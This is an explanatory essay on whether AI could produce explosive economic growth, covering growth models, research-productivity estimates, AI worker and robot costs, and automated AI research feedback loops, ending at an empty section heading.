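The idea production function can also explain why growth in the richest countries has been steady since 1900. Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. Then R^λ grows at λ × n, which pushes the growth rate of A up, while A^φ grows at φ times the growth rate of A, which pulls it down. The two forces balance when

λ × n = φ × growth rate of A

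and therefore

growth rate of A = (λ/φ) × n = r × n

If A grows faster than this, progress gets harder more quickly than the number of researchers rises, so growth slows until the two rates are equal.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Technology comes from research inside the model, but its long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Moving more people into research has a level effect, meaning that growth speeds up for a while and leaves the economy richer, but then returns to r × n.

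In Kremer's simplest version, where φ = 0, growth should have risen with the number of researchers after the war. Growth did not rise, so economists generally assume that φ is above zero. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the model explains why no economy has sustained growth far above the fastest rates of population growth, and why world growth stopped rising as population growth slowed.

Kremer estimated r by assuming that technology in the leading countries grows by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent, which makes r equal to 2. But the number of researchers has grown much faster than population, because a rising share of people work in research, so estimates that count researchers give a much lower r.

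### Ideas getting harder to find

The best-known estimates of research productivity come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, then divided a technology's growth rate by that number to get research productivity. The density of components on computer chips has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

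Erdil and Besiroglu take their value of r for the US economy, about 0.32, from this work. The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) recalculates the results with other wage adjustments, because graduates may have become less talented on average as more people went to college. One version assumes that skilled wages rose 1 percentage point a year faster than recorded. The table gives its results, with r calculated assuming λ = 1.

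| What researchers improved | Change in research productivity per year | φ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| US agriculture, 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −5.2% to −8.9% | 3.8 to 6.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, yet r is more than ten times higher for chips because chip density grew much faster than the number of researchers, which was itself growing fast. The gains did not carry over in full to the economy, since chips account for only a small part of spending. Research productivity did not fall in every series, and on one measure for cotton it rose by 2.3 percent a year.

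Critics dispute how research productivity should be measured, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Suppose the same number of researchers adds ten bushels an acre to corn yields every decade. Bloom and colleagues would find that research productivity is falling, because ten bushels is a smaller percentage of the yield each time. Some critics would call it constant, because the gain in bushels stays the same.

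Measuring research output in absolute gains instead of percentages, as the critics do, matters less for growth than it seems. When φ = 1, a constant research effort produces constant absolute gains, but percentage growth still fades unless the number of researchers rises. For the whole economy φ is about 2.5, so even the absolute gains from a constant research effort shrink. For chips φ is 0.2, and the critics' measure would reverse the finding.

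The low value of r also casts some doubt on the explanation of growth in the distant past. The old loop works only if r exceeds land's share of output. With r at 0.32, the loop would narrowly fail if that share were one-third, but it would work easily at one-tenth, a figure Kremer uses when he counts capital separately. Modern research spending may also be a poor guide to how farmers and craftsmen came up with ideas.

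The estimates imply that future growth will be slower if nothing replaces the missing people. If research effort stopped growing and φ were 3.1, TFP growth of 1 percent a year would halve in about 32 years. For this reason, Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible. If AI instead made the effective number of researchers grow by 30 percent a year, an r between 0.32 and 0.4 would eventually give TFP growth of about 9 to 11 percent a year, before counting any growth in capital or labor.

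### Institutions, energy and a single revolution

Some economists think institutions such as secure property rights and patents matter more than the number of people. Jones (1999) simulated a model with both in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* and found that the loop between people and ideas was essential, but that the most important cause of modern growth was arguably a rise in the share of output going to inventors. Kremer also allows that research may have become more productive around 1800 for social reasons. If institutions are the main constraint, plentiful AI researchers would speed up growth mostly in countries where firms can profit from new ideas and put them to use. Elsewhere, more ideas would do little, just as access to the world's technology did not make Zaire rich.

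Another explanation is that growth sped up mainly because people gained access to more energy. Before people burned coal on a large scale, most heat and mechanical power came from wood, animals and human muscle, all of which needed land, so the amount of land limited the energy supply. Coal removed that limit. This explanation is partly compatible with the theory of ideas, because miners and manufacturers needed inventions such as the steam engine to make full use of coal. But it implies that many more researchers would make growth much faster only if they also found ways to expand the energy supply quickly.

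Alternatively, the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-time event that followed no general law. Income per person can't have grown much for most of history, because if it had, people in the distant past would have been too poor to survive. On this view, growth was close to zero for thousands of years and then rose to about 2 percent a year. We can infer very little from one such event about whether AI researchers would speed up growth, or by how much.

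Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to institutional explanations but think the case for explosive growth holds even if the loop explains history poorly. The case requires only that society can multiply research effort and that the returns to it don't fall too quickly. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on modern estimates of r, which cover less than a century, instead of thousands of years of population data.

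## AI workers and machines that investment can multiply

If AI restarted the old feedback loop between people and ideas, growth would depend on the returns to research, which economists can estimate only roughly. A simpler argument doesn't rely on new ideas. Suppose technology stopped improving once machines could do any job a person can. Society could then build workers the way it builds factories, and output could grow as fast as investment multiplied them. The growth rate would depend mostly on what an AI worker costs.

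### Growth from investment alone

The capital stock grows when investment exceeds wear and tear:

growth rate of K = s × Y/K − δ

Here s is the saving rate, the share of output that people invest instead of consuming, and δ is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose the economy saves 25 percent of output, has $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output, and loses 5 percent of its capital a year. Capital then grows by 25/3 − 5, or about 3.3 percent a year.

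With a fixed workforce, this growth soon fades. In the production function from the first section, doubling capital alone cuts output per dollar of capital by 38 percent. Capital would then grow by only 0.1 percent a year, because investment would do little more than replace worn-out machines.

If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output. The ratio of output to capital (Y/K) then stays constant, and the economy grows indefinitely at s × Y/K − δ, where s is the saving rate and δ is the depreciation rate. A technical note from Coefficient Giving uses the same equation, with an example in which producing $1 of output a year takes $2 of machines. At 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, that economy would grow by 7.5 percent a year.

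Full automation alone therefore doesn't guarantee fast growth. With $3 of capital per $1 of output and a saving rate of 25 percent, growth stays at 3.3 percent. Reaching 30 percent with the same amount of capital per $1 of output would take a saving rate of 105 percent, which is impossible. Reaching it with 25 percent saving would require capital to fall to about $0.70 per $1 of output.

Investment can sustain growth even if machines don't replace workers perfectly. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of economic models, explains that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital only has to rise above 1. Below 1, the economy grows at the slower of two rates: the rate at which labor becomes more productive and the rate at which machines could multiply if labor were never short. Above 1, it grows at the faster of the two. The 2023 edition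 concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research.

Moll and Imas agree that a textbook growth model can easily produce a growth explosion from innocuous-looking numbers. But they doubt the assumptions, and have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

### The price of a digital worker

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap AI workers would have to be. They keep the production function Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, but let firms buy additional workers for c dollars each. The economy grows fastest if it puts 70 percent of its investment into AI workers and 30 percent into other capital. Each dollar of the combined stock then buys 0.7/c workers and 30 cents' worth of equipment. With A set to match the US economy in 2019, this gives

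output per dollar of capital = 1,262 × c^(−0.7)

To estimate c, they assume that AI software will one day use computation as efficiently as the human brain. They take Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. The H100, Nvidia's leading data-center chip when they wrote, can perform about four times as many and cost around $30,000. They assume that it runs at 40 percent of capacity for three years and uses another $30,000 of energy, which gives about 2 × 10^18 operations per dollar. A year of brain-scale computation needs about 3 × 10^22 operations, so an AI worker costs roughly $15,000.

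That figure is the cost of one year's work, but the model's input should be the price of the hardware. On the same assumptions, one worker's share of a chip costs about $19,000, which raises the required saving rate only from 20 to 23 percent.

The table applies the formula to a range of costs. The second and third columns ignore depreciation, as Erdil and Besiroglu do in their main calculation.

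| Cost per AI worker | Growth if people save 20% | Saving needed for 30% growth | Saving needed if 30% of capital wears out each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,500 | 54% | 11% | 22% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 46% | 93% |
| $100,000 | 8% | 75% | over 100% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 100% | over 100% |

If each digital worker costs $15,000, explosive growth needs only the saving rate that Western countries have had in the past. But Erdil and Besiroglu assume in their cost estimate that a chip lasts three years, so about a third of the digital workforce would need replacing every year. The last column is therefore more realistic than the third. In a footnote, they accept that heavy depreciation would double the required saving rate to 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

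The estimate of the brain's computation matters even more. Carlsmith's higher figure of 10^16 operations a second would raise the cost of an AI worker to $150,000, and the economy would have to invest its entire output to grow by 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would then be unlikely at the prices of the time. In a 2024 Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu said that growth could be explosive even if an AI worker cost around $100,000 a year, provided that people invested enough. By the formula in his paper with Erdil, they would have to invest at least three-quarters of output.

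Costs could also be lower than $15,000. Better software might need less computation than the brain does, and a company can copy its best AI system as often as it likes. Training that system could cost far more than running one copy, but the company could spread the training cost over a huge number of copies.

Hardware has probably become cheaper since 2023 as well. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years. At that pace, their AI worker, priced at $15,000 in 2023, would cost about $6,500 in 2026. Even with heavy depreciation, the required saving rate would be only 22 percent.

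This projection leaves out the effect of demand on prices. If Americans invested 20 percent of their 2019 output in AI workers at $15,000 each, they would buy 267 million a year, about one and a half times the number of people the country employed. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million of them. Buying on that scale would drive up chip prices until manufacturers expanded, so the formula describes growth after a long build-up of chip production better than growth in the first few years.

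Current prices for AI work are encouraging, but they cover only some tasks, and nobody can yet observe the price of an AI that does a whole job. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, notes that transcription, routine translation and one-off computer scripts typically cost far less from AI than from people, and that the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly every year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder thinks current systems are not close to it, and says his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

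### How much equipment each worker needs

The formula also depends on how easily cheap workers can make up for a lack of equipment. An American worker in 2019 had about $390,000 of buildings, machines and other capital to work with. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fast-growing economy, an AI worker has about $6,400. It produces less than a third as much as the American, but AI workers are so cheap that the economy can afford enormous numbers of them.

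Their production function allows this because it sets the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 1. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite a review of studies that puts it between 0.45 and 0.87 for the US. If the economy starts with the American mix of capital and workers, and the $15,000 worker and 20 percent saving stay the same, an elasticity of 0.87 lowers growth from 30 to about 24 percent, and 0.45 lowers it to about 10 percent. At 0.45, growth would be only 15 percent even if workers were free, because equipment would be scarce.

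These recalculated figures may be too low, since some of today's capital exists for people's comfort. AI workers don't need houses, and those that are only software don't need offices. But a robot on a building site still needs excavators and cranes, unless it is one itself. If the elasticity stays below 1, each further cut in the cost of AI workers raises growth by less, and the cost of everything else they use matters more.

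### Hanson's falling robot prices

Robin Hanson's 2001 model of machine intelligence relies on hardware continuing to get cheaper. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version, firms combine equipment, labor and land, and they can use capital either as equipment or as robots that do human work. The cost of effective capital halves every two years. At first robots cost more than people, so firms use capital only as equipment. Once renting a robot costs less than hiring a person, firms start using capital for both, and growth jumps even though the cost of capital has been falling at a steady rate.

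Let a be equipment's share of income and b labor's share, with land getting the rest. Before the switch, output grows at a/(1 − a) times the rate at which capital improves. Afterwards it grows at (a + b)/(1 − a − b) times that rate, because cheaper hardware now multiplies labor too. If the cost of hardware halves every two years, capital improves by about 35 percent a year. With illustrative shares of 10 percent for equipment and 50 percent for labor, growth rises from about 4 percent to about 52 percent. Trammell and Korinek put the rate after the switch in Hanson's more detailed model at 45 percent, while Erdil and Besiroglu give 40.

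The jump is much smaller if ordinary equipment keeps improving but robots don't. Growth after the switch is then a/(1 − a − b) times the rate of improvement, or about 9 percent with the same shares. So most of Hanson's acceleration comes from assuming that the cost of a robot worker keeps falling as fast as the cost of computing. That assumption is plausible for a robot's computer but much less so for its motors and joints.

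Without land, growth in Hanson's model would rise without limit. Land keeps it constant because no amount of investment can produce more of it.

### Machines that build machines

Investment can multiply robots indefinitely only if robots can also make robots. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which producing robots takes both capital and labor. If that labor has to be human, the number of people limits how many robots there can be, and robots raise the ceiling on output without producing lasting growth.

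If robots can help make other robots, the outcome depends on how good they are at it. Suppose capital is plentiful and each unit of robot work in the robot factory produces 0.8 units of new robot work. The first unit leads to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51, and the total levels off at five times the first unit. If each unit produces more than one, the total has no such limit. Robots that could do nearly every job except making other robots would produce less than one, so their total would be limited.

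Binder estimates how fast such an economy could copy itself by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. The 2017 US tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder combines them with a method from the mathematician John von Neumann, which finds the highest single rate at which some mix of industries could enlarge every stock of equipment while also replacing everything used up in production.

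Suppose an industry makes its own machines. For every $1 of annual output, it needs 60 cents' worth of machines and uses up 40 cents of materials, energy and worn-out parts. If it reinvests the remaining 60 cents, it doubles its machines within a year.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American methods from 2017 could double its output roughly every year. Doubling would take longer with construction time included, but still well under two years. It would take 20 months if only half of output were reinvested, and closer to two years if the economy gave up fossil fuels. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive barely changes the result, because each industry uses them in fixed proportions and they are a small part of its costs. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, by contrast, the same increase cuts growth from 30 to 6 percent.

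Doubling in one year is also far faster than the 3 percent growth that a capital-output ratio of 3 implies. Much of the ordinary capital stock is houses, shops, offices and roads, which a self-copying industrial sector hardly needs. Binder's fastest-growing economy mostly makes machinery, materials, energy and factories. The one-year estimate is an upper limit on how fast the industrial core could expand, and a society that also wants new homes and hospitals would grow more slowly.

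Binder measures physical output and chooses not to convert it into GDP, because prices would change drastically. Even if machinery doubled every year, gross world product could grow at a different rate, because goods can make up a smaller share of it as they get cheaper.

The doubling time also applies only after the automated economy exists. In a separate model of the transition with 71 sectors, Binder finds that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, or 19 percent growth a year, and then double again in the next two. Robot production now doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and actual construction rates may slow it further.

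In Erdil and Besiroglu's main example, their equation gives 30 percent growth if investment responds to saving without delay, 24 percent with an average lag of one year, and about 19 percent with a lag of a little over three years. Either lag puts growth below the explosive threshold, though they call the reduction minor next to the other uncertainties. At the longer lag, the economy would have to save 40 percent of output instead of 20 to get back to 30 percent growth.

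### Robots for physical work

The $15,000 figure covers only computation. Besiroglu cites estimates that people could do around 30 percent of work in the US remotely, so AI would probably need some kind of body to do the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an industrial robot for tasks such as spot welding at around $100,000, but they leave robots out of their main calculation because they expect mass production to lower prices.

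If 70 percent of AI workers needed such a robot, the average worker would cost $85,000, and growth at a 20 percent saving rate would drop to about 9 percent. Binder expects humanoid robots to cost tens of thousands of dollars each once manufacturers make as many of them as cars, since the parts are similar. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. At Binder's illustrative price of $30,000, growth would be about 16 percent.

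But these calculations count one machine as one worker, and a machine could run all 168 hours of the week, more than four times a 40-hour working week. If AI workers ran continuously and each replaced 4.2 people, growth would be about 24 percent with the $100,000 robot and 45 percent with the $30,000 one. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labor at $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous running. This assumes that the robot works as fast as a person, never breaks down and always has something to do, and no general-purpose robot yet comes close. Robots raise costs a great deal, but if they were reliable, their longer hours could make up for most of the increase.

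### More workers or richer consumers

Adding AI workers differs from adding people because AI workers don't buy groceries or rent apartments. If the population doubles and every newcomer works and spends like everyone else, output doubles while each person consumes the same as before. The host of Hear This Idea described this as an economy growing out instead of up. With AI workers, consumption doubles only if every existing person consumes twice as much. Moll and Imas say a growth explosion requires, among other things, somebody to buy the output and firms to invest to produce it.

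Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in the objection, and say the problem would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI didn't also speed up research. They reply that, with existing technology, the rich already consume far more than the average person. Raising everyone to the living standard of a country's wealthiest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude.

Output has plenty of room to grow, though not unlimited room. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the life of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At 30 percent growth a year, output would reach ten times today's level in just under nine years. After that, growth would increasingly depend on goods and services that even the rich don't buy today. Some things wealthy people buy, such as a house in the best part of town, can't be given to everyone.

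In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a written debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy argued that abundance in some industries wouldn't carry over to the whole economy. If people wanted only a little more of a service that AI had made cheap, its share of GDP would shrink, as lighting's did. Clancy estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that the economy would grow about 20 percent a year for a decade once AI can do most human work, while Besiroglu estimated 65 percent.

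Investment can postpone the problem, because GDP also includes new factories, chips and robots. An economy that put half its output into machines could grow very quickly for several years before consumers had to buy what the machines made. But firms will keep building only if they expect someone to buy what the factories produce.

### Whether people would save enough

Most rich countries invest around a fifth of what they produce, so explosive growth may require people to save much more. Expecting to be rich is a reason to save less, since a dollar is worth less to someone who will soon have plenty. A high return on investment is a reason to save more. Economists usually weigh the two with a simple rule:

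growth rate of consumption = (return on capital − impatience) / θ

Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount the future. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If θ is 2, a person who consumes 1 percent more values an extra dollar 2 percent less.

In the economy where $0.70 of capital produces $1 of output a year and 5 percent of capital wears out annually, the return on capital is about 138 percent a year. With impatience of 2 percent and θ of 2, people save about half of their income, and the economy grows by 68 percent a year. If θ is 4, so that they care much less about becoming even richer, they save 27 percent and growth is still 34 percent. With such high returns, the wish to spread consumption over time would not by itself rule out explosive growth.

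The rule assumes that savers receive the full return and expect to keep it. Taxes, the risk of expropriation, or a few firms taking most of the profit could weaken the incentive to save. On the other hand, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that AI could concentrate wealth among people who already save a large share of their income. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of their output because those that didn't would fall behind their rivals.

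Expectations of future wealth could reduce investment more before AI can do most work than after. People who believed they would be rich in ten years would have a reason to spend more now, while the return on saving was still ordinary. That would leave less money for the first chip plants and robot factories, when the automated economy was smallest.

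## When automated research feeds back into growth

Investment in AI workers and machines could produce growth without new ideas. If AI also does research, part of output funds AI researchers, who improve technology, which raises output and funds more researchers. This is the old loop between people and ideas, except that investment rather than births increases the number of researchers. It can make growth speed up even as new ideas get harder to find.

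### The condition for acceleration

Write output as

Y = A × K^β × F^(1−β)

K now covers every accumulable input, including AI workers and robots. F covers the inputs that investment can't increase, such as land and the labor for tasks that only people can do. The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when all accumulable inputs rise by 1 percent. It is about 0.3 today, and it would come close to 1 if machines could do all work and land mattered little.

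Suppose society always spends the same share of output on AI researchers and the same share on new capital. Research effort then grows as fast as output, and in the long run so does capital. A eventually grows r times as fast as research effort, where r is the returns to research. Therefore

growth rate of Y = r × growth rate of Y + β × growth rate of Y

On its own, the loop produces steady positive growth only if r + β is exactly 1. If the sum is smaller, growth fades unless something outside the loop, such as a growing population, sustains it. If the sum is larger, growth is hyperbolic, meaning it keeps speeding up. With r at about 0.32, Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the US, hyperbolic growth requires β to exceed about 0.68.

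If capital and research effort both grow tenfold along with output, the tenfold increase in research effort eventually multiplies A by 10^0.32, or about 2.1. Growth can continue at the same pace only if the larger inputs produce at least ten times the original output.

| β | Output from ten times the capital | Output with ten times the research as well | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (roughly today) | 2 times | 4.2 times | Fades |
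| 0.68 | 4.8 times | 10 times | Steady |
| 0.95 (machines do all work, land earns 5% of income) | 8.9 times | 18.6 times | Speeds up |

At this value of r, doubling A takes almost nine times as much research effort, so ideas are getting much harder to find. But in the last row, ten times the machines produce 8.9 times the output. Research has to raise output by only another 12 percent to keep growth steady, and it raises it by far more than that.

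Growth could accelerate before AI does all the work. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, shifting a share f of people's work to machines raises β from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.7 × f. If AI does all the research, growth then accelerates once machines do about 54 percent of the other work. If AI does the same share of research as of other work, that share has to reach about 69 percent. With an elasticity below 1, β would fall again as machines became abundant, and these thresholds would no longer hold.

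At r = 0.32 the feedback from research also starts slowly. Suppose machines do all the work, land doesn't matter and investment alone produces growth of 30 percent a year. If TFP starts out growing by 1 percent a year, research effort grows as fast as output and λ equals 1, total growth is about 38 percent after five years and 60 percent after ten, and output doubles annually by the thirteenth year. For most of the first decade, the explosive growth would come mainly from investment. Research would matter sooner if the arrival of AI suddenly increased the number of researchers.

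### What could weaken the returns to research

The calculation assumes that r stays the same while research expands far beyond historical levels, but r could fall as technologies approach physical limits. The usual estimates also describe research in which people, laboratories and materials grew together, because Bloom and colleagues measured research input by dividing all research spending by wages. If AI multiplied only the thinking, and experiments stayed expensive or slow, the same increase in researchers would produce less.

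Competition between firms could weaken the loop too. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that choose between small improvements and riskier combinations of distant ideas. AI makes the distant combinations easier, but it also helps rivals replace new products sooner, so inventors have less time to profit from them. Under some conditions, once AI does more than a certain share of research, firms in the model turn back to small improvements, and knowledge may grow more slowly. The paper also cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics shrank by almost 5 percent.

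### AI in production, in research or in both

Trammell and Korinek revised their survey in 2025 and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. The revised version treats AI that makes goods separately from AI that does research. The table gives their main cases, and the last row applies the condition derived above.

| What AI can do | Further assumption | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fully | Machines and workers remain complements | About 2% a year per person in rich countries |
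| All production | A machine can build a fixed number of machines a year | Fast and steady |
| All production | Machines also keep getting better at building machines | Rises without limit |
| All production | Land earns 5% of income and TFP grows 1% a year | Steady at about 20% a year |
| Only the making of machines | Machines and workers remain complements in consumer goods | Machines multiply, but consumption grows only as fast as workers become more productive |
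| Only research | | May speed up or stay limited |
| Production and research | r + β is above 1 | Rises to infinity at a finite date |

The 20 percent figure comes from dividing TFP growth by 1 − β, which is 0.05 when land earns 5 percent of income. Capital earns about a third of income today, so the same TFP growth supports output growth of only 1.5 percent. An earlier edition of the survey calls growth that rises without limit a Type I explosion, and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date a Type II explosion.

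AI that does only research falls well short of the condition. With β still at 0.3 and r at 0.32, the sum is 0.62, so a one-off increase in AI researchers would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. A tenfold increase would eventually make A about twice as large, and output would rise somewhat more as capital caught up. Growth could stay high only if something outside the loop kept making AI researchers cheaper. If they needed only chips, and the price of computation kept halving every 2.5 years, growth would eventually settle at around 25 percent a year. Reaching that rate would take a decade or two, and it is doubtful that AI researchers would need only chips. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation but may not produce it on its own.

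They also argue that firms will eventually automate production even if robots never get cheaper. As an economy accumulates equipment, wages rise until building a robot becomes more profitable than building more equipment. In their model, this happens when capital per worker exceeds α/(1 − α) times the price of a robot, where α is equipment's share of income. If α is 0.3, the $390,000 of capital per American worker in 2019 would already justify paying about $900,000 for a robot that could do everything a worker does and lasted as long as other equipment. On these numbers, the obstacle is that robots can't yet do everything a worker does, since firms would buy one that could even at a high price.

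### Loops between software, chips and the wider economy

A single r for the whole economy hides large differences between industries. Software and chips improve much faster than most products, and AI researchers run on both. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest loop, in which better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. In the conventional model, past growth rates indicate whether this loop would explode. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, r for software is above 1, and the loop can accelerate without new chips.

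*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation that matches recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years.

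Automating 5 percent of chip research can be enough to make growth accelerate, as an example with an invented figure for software shows. Suppose AI does all software research, with r at 0.8. Software can't accelerate by itself, but it magnifies growth in computing power, so 1 percent more computing eventually gives 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 percent more AI researchers. If AI does 5 percent of chip research, those extra researchers raise the total effort in chip research by 0.25 percent. Bloom and colleagues' data imply an r of about 5 for chip density, so chips improve by 1.25 percent. This is more than the 1 percent at the start of the round, so each round is larger than the last.

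With r for software at 0.7, the same round yields only 0.83 percent, and the loop dies out. Small changes in poorly measured parameters can therefore determine whether growth explodes in the model. The example also assumes that returns to chip research will stay as they were from 1971 to 2014, but they may fall as transistors approach the size of atoms.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. That condition is demanding. So is their starting point, because AI doing all software research goes well beyond anything the laboratories report. The six-year figure also comes from a model economy where output can pay for new research and equipment without the delays of building them.

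Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that each loop is enough by itself at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production, in which AI raises output and the output buys more chips. These odds are not independent support for the simulation, because they draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors. They also concern AI progress after AI research is automated, not growth in GWP.

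### Whether the loop sustains itself today

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Halperin, ask how strong the software loop already is. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without further growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute (the computation used to create a model). They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. By one measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has fallen by a factor of 700.

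The loop has three links, and it sustains itself if their product is above 1. They are

- the returns to AI research (r)
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gets one point better
- the number of points AI gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent, multiplied by 100

The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into a single scale. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. They estimate from data on past models that each 1 percent of extra efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which makes the third link 6.5. The second link must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that is one point better has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent, because gaining the next point takes roughly that much extra effort.

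Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

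The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable but fragile. The 9 percent is an average, and the group expects the effect of each point to grow. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the figure would be 17 percent, above the threshold. The estimate of r is just as uncertain. One of the sources they list estimates recent algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold 7 percent. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than the group assumes, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

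A loop below the threshold still speeds up AI progress. At 9 percent per point, each 1 percent improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 0.56 percent. Summed over all rounds, the loop would make progress about 2.3 times as fast as outside inputs alone would. Progress would slow again if companies stopped adding people and chips.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from the companies that sell it. The fourfold estimate appeared in Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared its models with human researchers in making decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64 percent of the time, up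 from 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

None of these figures measures research output. AI may make it easy to write more code than a task needs, and the growth in OpenAI's share measures how much AI the company uses, which may have started from almost nothing. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times, but these are also self-reported. Self-reports can be badly wrong, and a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The upward trend since then is fairly clear because several measures agree on it, but its size is uncertain.

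Cunningham and colleagues want the laboratories to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and AI research work, and to run randomized trials with models of different ability. These data would make the calculation much more informative, because there is almost no direct evidence on how much research effort a better model adds.

### Limits on compute and experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of its products, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If experiments and researchers are strong complements, a million extra AI researchers with no extra chips would mostly wait for results. An attempt to estimate how easily researchers and experiments can replace each other was inconclusive.

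It is also unclear how much compute future experiments will need. If better algorithms let researchers learn as much from smaller tests, each improvement could free compute for more experiments. If researchers have to test each idea at the scale of the newest models, the compute needed per experiment will grow as fast as the models do.

Training compute could hold back progress in another way. One study found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, perhaps because many new algorithms pay off only with a lot of compute. An extreme version of this has

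C = min(A, T) × T

where C is ability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms raise ability only until A equals T. After that, AI researchers could improve algorithms a thousandfold without making the models any better. A possible reply is that companies developed algorithms for large models because they expected to have more compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that work better at the existing scale.

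AI may also speed up only some parts of AI research. Suppose a training run has two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them almost free. Total cost then falls by almost half, and the gains stop until AI can improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts like this, with the fastest gains where researchers can check results cheaply, such as in making models run faster on given chips.

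Companies can get around a shortage of compute by buying more, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But the spending behind this growth can't outpace the economy forever. A budget that started at a thousandth of world output and tripled every year would exceed world output in less than seven years. Spending could keep growing that fast only if AI greatly increased world output.

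### Faster AI without faster GDP growth

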